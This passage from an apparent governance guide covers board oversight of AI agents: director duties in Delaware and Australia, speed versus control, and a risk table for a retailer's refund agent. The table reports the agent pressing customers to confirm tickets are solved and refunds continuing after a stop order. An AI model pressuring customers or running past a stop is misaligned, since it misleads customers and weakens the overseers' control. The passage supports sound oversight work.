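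The Delaware test is hard to meet because it requires bad faith, whereas a director breaches the Australian duty by failing to do what a reasonable director would have done. A board with a genuine but poor reporting system might therefore escape an oversight claim in Delaware and still breach its duty in Australia. None of these Delaware cases involved AI agents. An oversight claim would probably be strongest where an agent affects safety or legal compliance, and weak where the agent only pays too many refunds.

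Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, suggests that stakeholders may also expect more diligence from boards as AI helps directors analyse and question more information. This is a prediction and does not describe current law.

### Will the board start managing, or slow everything down?

Directors can ask about access keys and payment queues without doing management's job if the board sets limits and examines evidence, while management decides how to stay within those limits. For example, the board can insist that no fault may cost more than $40,000, but it shouldn't rewrite the agent's instructions. Directors work part-time, and if they choose the controls, they will find it harder to criticise those controls later.

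Directors need a "minimum viable understanding" of AI, according to AICD and the Human Technology Institute, but they don't need to become engineers. If the board lacks that understanding, the two organisations suggest training, recruitment or an advisory committee. Evans and colleagues expect boards to be more involved than usual in the short term, but a company with hundreds of agents can't put each one before its board. A large retailer might leave the refund agent to a committee and reserve the board's time for agents that could cause much larger losses or injure someone.

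The worry about speed is more serious, because delay costs money. Suppose clerks make errors on 1% of refunds and the agent would make them on 0.2%. At 2,000 refunds a day, the clerks make 16 more errors a day than the agent would. If each error costs $80, a month's delay costs about $38,000, nearly as much as the board would accept losing from a single fault. APRA says that failing to embrace AI may put businesses at a strategic disadvantage. The employment platform SEEK, in a case study for the Governance Institute of Australia, warns that organisations that "over-govern" will struggle to benefit from agents.

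Managers seem to want both speed and control. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The article quotes the chief executive of the consultancy Avanade but does not name a sponsor. Of the respondents, 87% said AI initiatives need faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also said the way AI is approved, monitored and controlled needs to be more effective. Among companies that had deployed or scaled AI at speed, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems. Without a figure for slower companies, this doesn't show that speed caused the problems.

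Some delay comes from duplicated checks, which a company can remove without accepting more risk. The Australian telecommunications company Telstra found that its council for approving high-impact AI overlapped with other functions and might not scale. According to the AICD and Human Technology Institute guide, Telstra redesigned the council to consider only risks specific to AI and left privacy and cyber security to existing reviews. The guide describes the new process as faster but gives no figure.

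Numerical limits can also save time. If the retailer's managers can show that a change keeps the agent within every limit, they don't need to wait for the next board meeting.

### A one-page report on the refund agent

The head of customer service, who owns the agent, could report to the board in a single table. The actual table would also give the date of each piece of evidence.

| What the board limits | Limit | Latest evidence | Within the limit? |
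| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from one fault | $40,000 | $8,000 if the daily check catches a faulty update on the first day; up to $400,000 in a day at worst | Not for the largest faults |
| Routine wrong refunds | $10,000 a month | One error in a sample of 600 suggests about $8,000, but the true figure could be $37,000 | Unclear |
| Refunds above $200 on an order without approval | None | The payment system refused every attempt in tests | Yes |
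| Customers whose data one failure could expose | One | In tests, the agent could open only the order under discussion | Yes |
| Refunds more than 60 seconds after a stop order | None | 14 from a queue; one helper's key also still worked | No |
| Requests that ten clerks can handle | At least 400 a day | 130 in half a day, or about 260 a day | No |
| Model changes without a retest | None | One new model; staff retested it and read all 20 changed outcomes | Yes |
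| Gaps that nobody has accepted | None | The agent may press customers to confirm that a ticket is solved | No |

The board can continue, restrict or stop the agent. Stopping it looks cautious, but the clerks can handle only 260 of the 2,000 daily requests, so the queue would grow by 1,740 a day. Letting it continue unchanged would be reckless, because the worst fault would pass the $40,000 limit within three hours and the stop button doesn't yet stop everything. The report therefore supports a restriction. The board could approve the agent for another 30 days on these conditions:

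- The automated check on refunds runs every hour and pauses the agent if it flags ten or more. It normally flags about one.
- IT makes the stop order freeze the queue and revoke helpers' keys, then repeats the drill within 14 days.
- The agent gets no new tools or wider permissions during the 30 days.
- The head of customer service measures how often customers write again after a ticket closes, and brings a proposal to fix or accept the remaining risk.
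- Management presents a plan to restore the clerks' capacity to 400 requests a day.

The hourly check deals with large faults and the daily check with smaller ones. If the hourly check detects 60% of wrong refunds, a fault would have to cause about 15 wrong refunds an hour to produce enough flags for a pause. A slightly smaller fault could cost nearly $29,000 a day if the refunds are of average size, which is within the limit if the daily check catches it on the first day. The loss could be higher if the wrong refunds are unusually large or don't contradict any record, so the retailer should test the arrangement with planted faults of both these kinds.

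Routine losses will remain uncertain for a while. Even checking a sample of 3,000 refunds, which would take 150 hours, probably would not rule out a loss of about $17,000 a month. The board can reduce the uncertainty by combining monthly samples, as long as the agent stays the same. In the meantime, it has to decide whether it can tolerate a loss that is probably near $8,000 but might be several times larger, and the minutes should record its decision and the reason.

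The board should also decide now what happens if the repeat drill fails. The agent could keep assessing claims while employees make every payment. If each approval took three minutes, ten clerks could approve about 1,600 refunds in an eight-hour day, so the queue would grow by 400 a day instead of 1,740.
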